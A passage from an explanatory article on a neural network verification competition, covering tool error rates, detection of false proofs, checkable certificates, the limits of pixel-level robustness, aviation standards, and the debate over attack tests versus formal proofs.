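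| Tool | Credited proofs | Credited violations | Incorrect result or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| Act | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |

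The last column combines errors that differ greatly in seriousness. A tool may have claimed a proof when a counterexample exists, which would make the verified accuracy too high. It may have reported a violation that does not exist, which would only make the verified accuracy too low. Or it may have detected a real violation but supplied an invalid counterexample, or none. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which would explain why none of its reported violations counted.

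NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where the best tools proved 418 properties and refuted the other 662. It received credit for 390 of the 418 proofs, so at most 28 of the 86 penalties can concern properties that hold. At least 58 concern properties with a real counterexample, where NeuralSAT either claimed a false proof or supplied a bad counterexample. The published totals do not show how many of each error it made, or which one led to α,β-CROWN's single penalty.

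The count can also be too low, because the organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox estimates a network's output range from samples and optimisation, and its developer acknowledges that its claims of safety are unsound. It still received credit for 204 proofs and lost points on only two problems.

A more important case is a small vision transformer benchmark, where Act claimed proofs for all 200 problems and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so Act received full marks. On a benchmark of distorted digits, where 64 properties hold and eight do not, Act proved the 64, refuted one of the others and received penalties on the remaining seven. A tool that wrongly reports "safe" would produce that pattern, but so would one that produces invalid counterexamples. The transformer result could be a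 real advance, but it needs an independent check before anyone treats it as a verified accuracy of 100%.

### Stricter checks and known answers

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's constraints by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be accepted as correct. For example, if the lowest margin in the permitted set is 0.00005, the network is robust, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input with that margin would count as a violation.

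In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted set. They then ran the network on it with fixed versions of the software. If the output met the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample counted as proof that the property was false. If it missed them by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the result could not be used to penalise another tool's proof. The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a result very close to the boundary could differ on another computer.

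Benchmarks with known answers can expose errors that every other tool misses. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns logical formulas into networks. A formula contains clauses such as "a or b or not c", where each letter is true (1) or false (0). That clause is false only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. A neuron computing ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. The network has one such neuron per clause, plus others that rule out inputs between 0 and 1, so it has a violating input exactly when all the clauses can be true together. The designer knew the right answers because they generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without.

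SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and received its only penalty of the competition on this benchmark. The scoring did not yet use the known answers as the ground truth, but the organisers want to explore this for future rounds.

### Proofs that another program can check

Checking a claimed proof separately would be more reliable than waiting for a rival to refute it. The verifier would record each proof in a form that a small, simple program can check. For the pair of cancelling neurons, the record would contain the two cases from the split at x = 0 and the sum that gives the margin in each. The program only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the sums are right. This check does not depend on how the verifier chose the cases, so a bug in the search cannot produce a false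 proof that passes.

This matters more now that AI can write verifiers. Vibecheck's developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it came second in both tracks of the competition without a recorded error. A checker would let people rely on Vibecheck's results without reviewing all of its code.

Research on such proofs is growing, and Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term requirement for the competition. A proof record can become very long if the proof needs many splits. Checking the record also doesn't account for the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic. Tobler's certifier has a formally verified implementation, but Murray still found false certificates because the proof described a network that uses exact arithmetic. The statement to be proved has to include the rounding in the deployed program.

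### New images

A verified accuracy describes the images that the verifier checked and is a statistical estimate for new ones. De Palma's student network was provably robust on 64.60% of 10,000 test images at 2/255. The share for new images would probably be within about one percentage point of that, provided they came from the same source and nobody had used the test images to choose settings. With only 500 test images, the margin would be about four points.

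Verified results on test images do not show which new images are safe. A verifier can check each new image separately, but without a label it can prove only that the network's prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. For example, it may prove that a network classifies a cat as a dog under every allowed perturbation.

### Rotations, weather and physical objects

Many ordinary changes fall outside the permitted set. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255. Moving the picture one pixel to the right changes the fourth value from 255 to 0. No proof at 8/255 covers this change, although the picture looks the same to a person. Rotations have the same effect along sharp edges, and a sticker on a traffic sign can change hundreds of pixels by large amounts.

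Robustness to small pixel changes transfers poorly to some of these cases. Engstrom and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training against pixel changes gives little protection against rotations and shifts. Yin and colleagues reported the same year that it helps against distortions of fine detail, such as noise and some kinds of blur, but makes networks worse at handling fog and reduced contrast. A plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast alter.

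There is less evidence about certified networks. Mao and colleagues conclude in CTBENCH that certified training has the potential to improve accuracy on images unlike the training data. This finding concerns average accuracy under fixed distortions, so it does not guarantee robustness to the worst rotation or fog.

Verifiers can handle other changes if somebody describes them mathematically. One competition benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves. Its designers calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement and give the verifier that range. The ranges also allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces, so a proof is still valid but harder to find. Three tools each proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre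 or a four-thousandth of a degree, so the proofs offer little assurance for a robot moving through a room.

The benchmark of distorted digits places a generative network in front of the classifier and lets the verifier vary the generator's settings, which control how slanted the digit is. Six tools decided all 72 properties, proving 64 of them. These proofs cover only the slanted digits that the generator can produce. If it draws some kinds of slant badly or not at all, the classifier may still fail on real digits slanted in those ways.

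### Standards and aviation

ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, but it sets no general radius or pass mark. The organisation using it has to decide which changes matter for its system, and a correct proof can be irrelevant if the property is badly chosen. A companion report from 2021 describes statistical and empirical tests as well as formal methods.

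The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also treats proof as an addition to testing. In its guidance on machine learning, it asks developers for evidence that a trained network behaves stably within the conditions it was designed for. In 2023 it published a joint report with Collins Aerospace on how formal methods could supply some of that evidence.

Verification tools can already handle small aviation networks. The competition includes Collins networks for predicting when a part needs maintenance, which have at most 262,000 weights and 800 inputs. Seven tools decided all 62 properties, of which 45 hold and 17 do not. Three tools also decided all 186 properties of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. These networks are much easier to verify than photograph classifiers because they have few inputs.

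By contrast, four tools found violations of all six properties of a larger Collins network, which has 1.2 million input values. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found violations of 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any. In both cases, the only definite answers came from searching for counterexamples.

### The case for attack tests, and the reply

Practitioners argue that attack tests remain necessary because the most accurate robust networks are too large to verify. Unlike verifiers, attacks can also run on the deployed program itself, with its real rounding, hardware and image processing, so any failure they find is a failure of the system in use.

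The competition results give some support for relying on them, because more elaborate searches added little on four benchmarks of image classifiers, including the one built from certified networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for violations with PGD alone, found 205 across the four benchmarks. Adding up the violations found by the best tool on each benchmark gives 210.

SuperSimple found none of the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Those networks are artificial, but PGD also missed misclassified perturbed versions of at least a tenth of the test images on one of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks, which was not designed to hide them. Without a proof, a developer cannot tell whether an attack has missed such images on their own network.

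Sampling methods are practical for large networks but give a weaker guarantee than full verification. Tumlin and colleagues' tool can draw random inputs from the permitted set and calculate a range that will contain the output for a new random input with a chosen probability. This works for networks of any design, and the running time depends mainly on how fast the network runs. However, an attacker does not choose inputs at random and needs only one harmful image.

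Nobody disputes the practitioners' point that large networks need attack tests, but a developer cannot claim from those tests alone that a system withstands every change in a defined set, however many attacks have failed. If the system has to meet that requirement, the developer can use a smaller network that a verifier can handle, as in the maintenance and collision-avoidance examples, or give the large network a role in which an undetected failure does limited harm.
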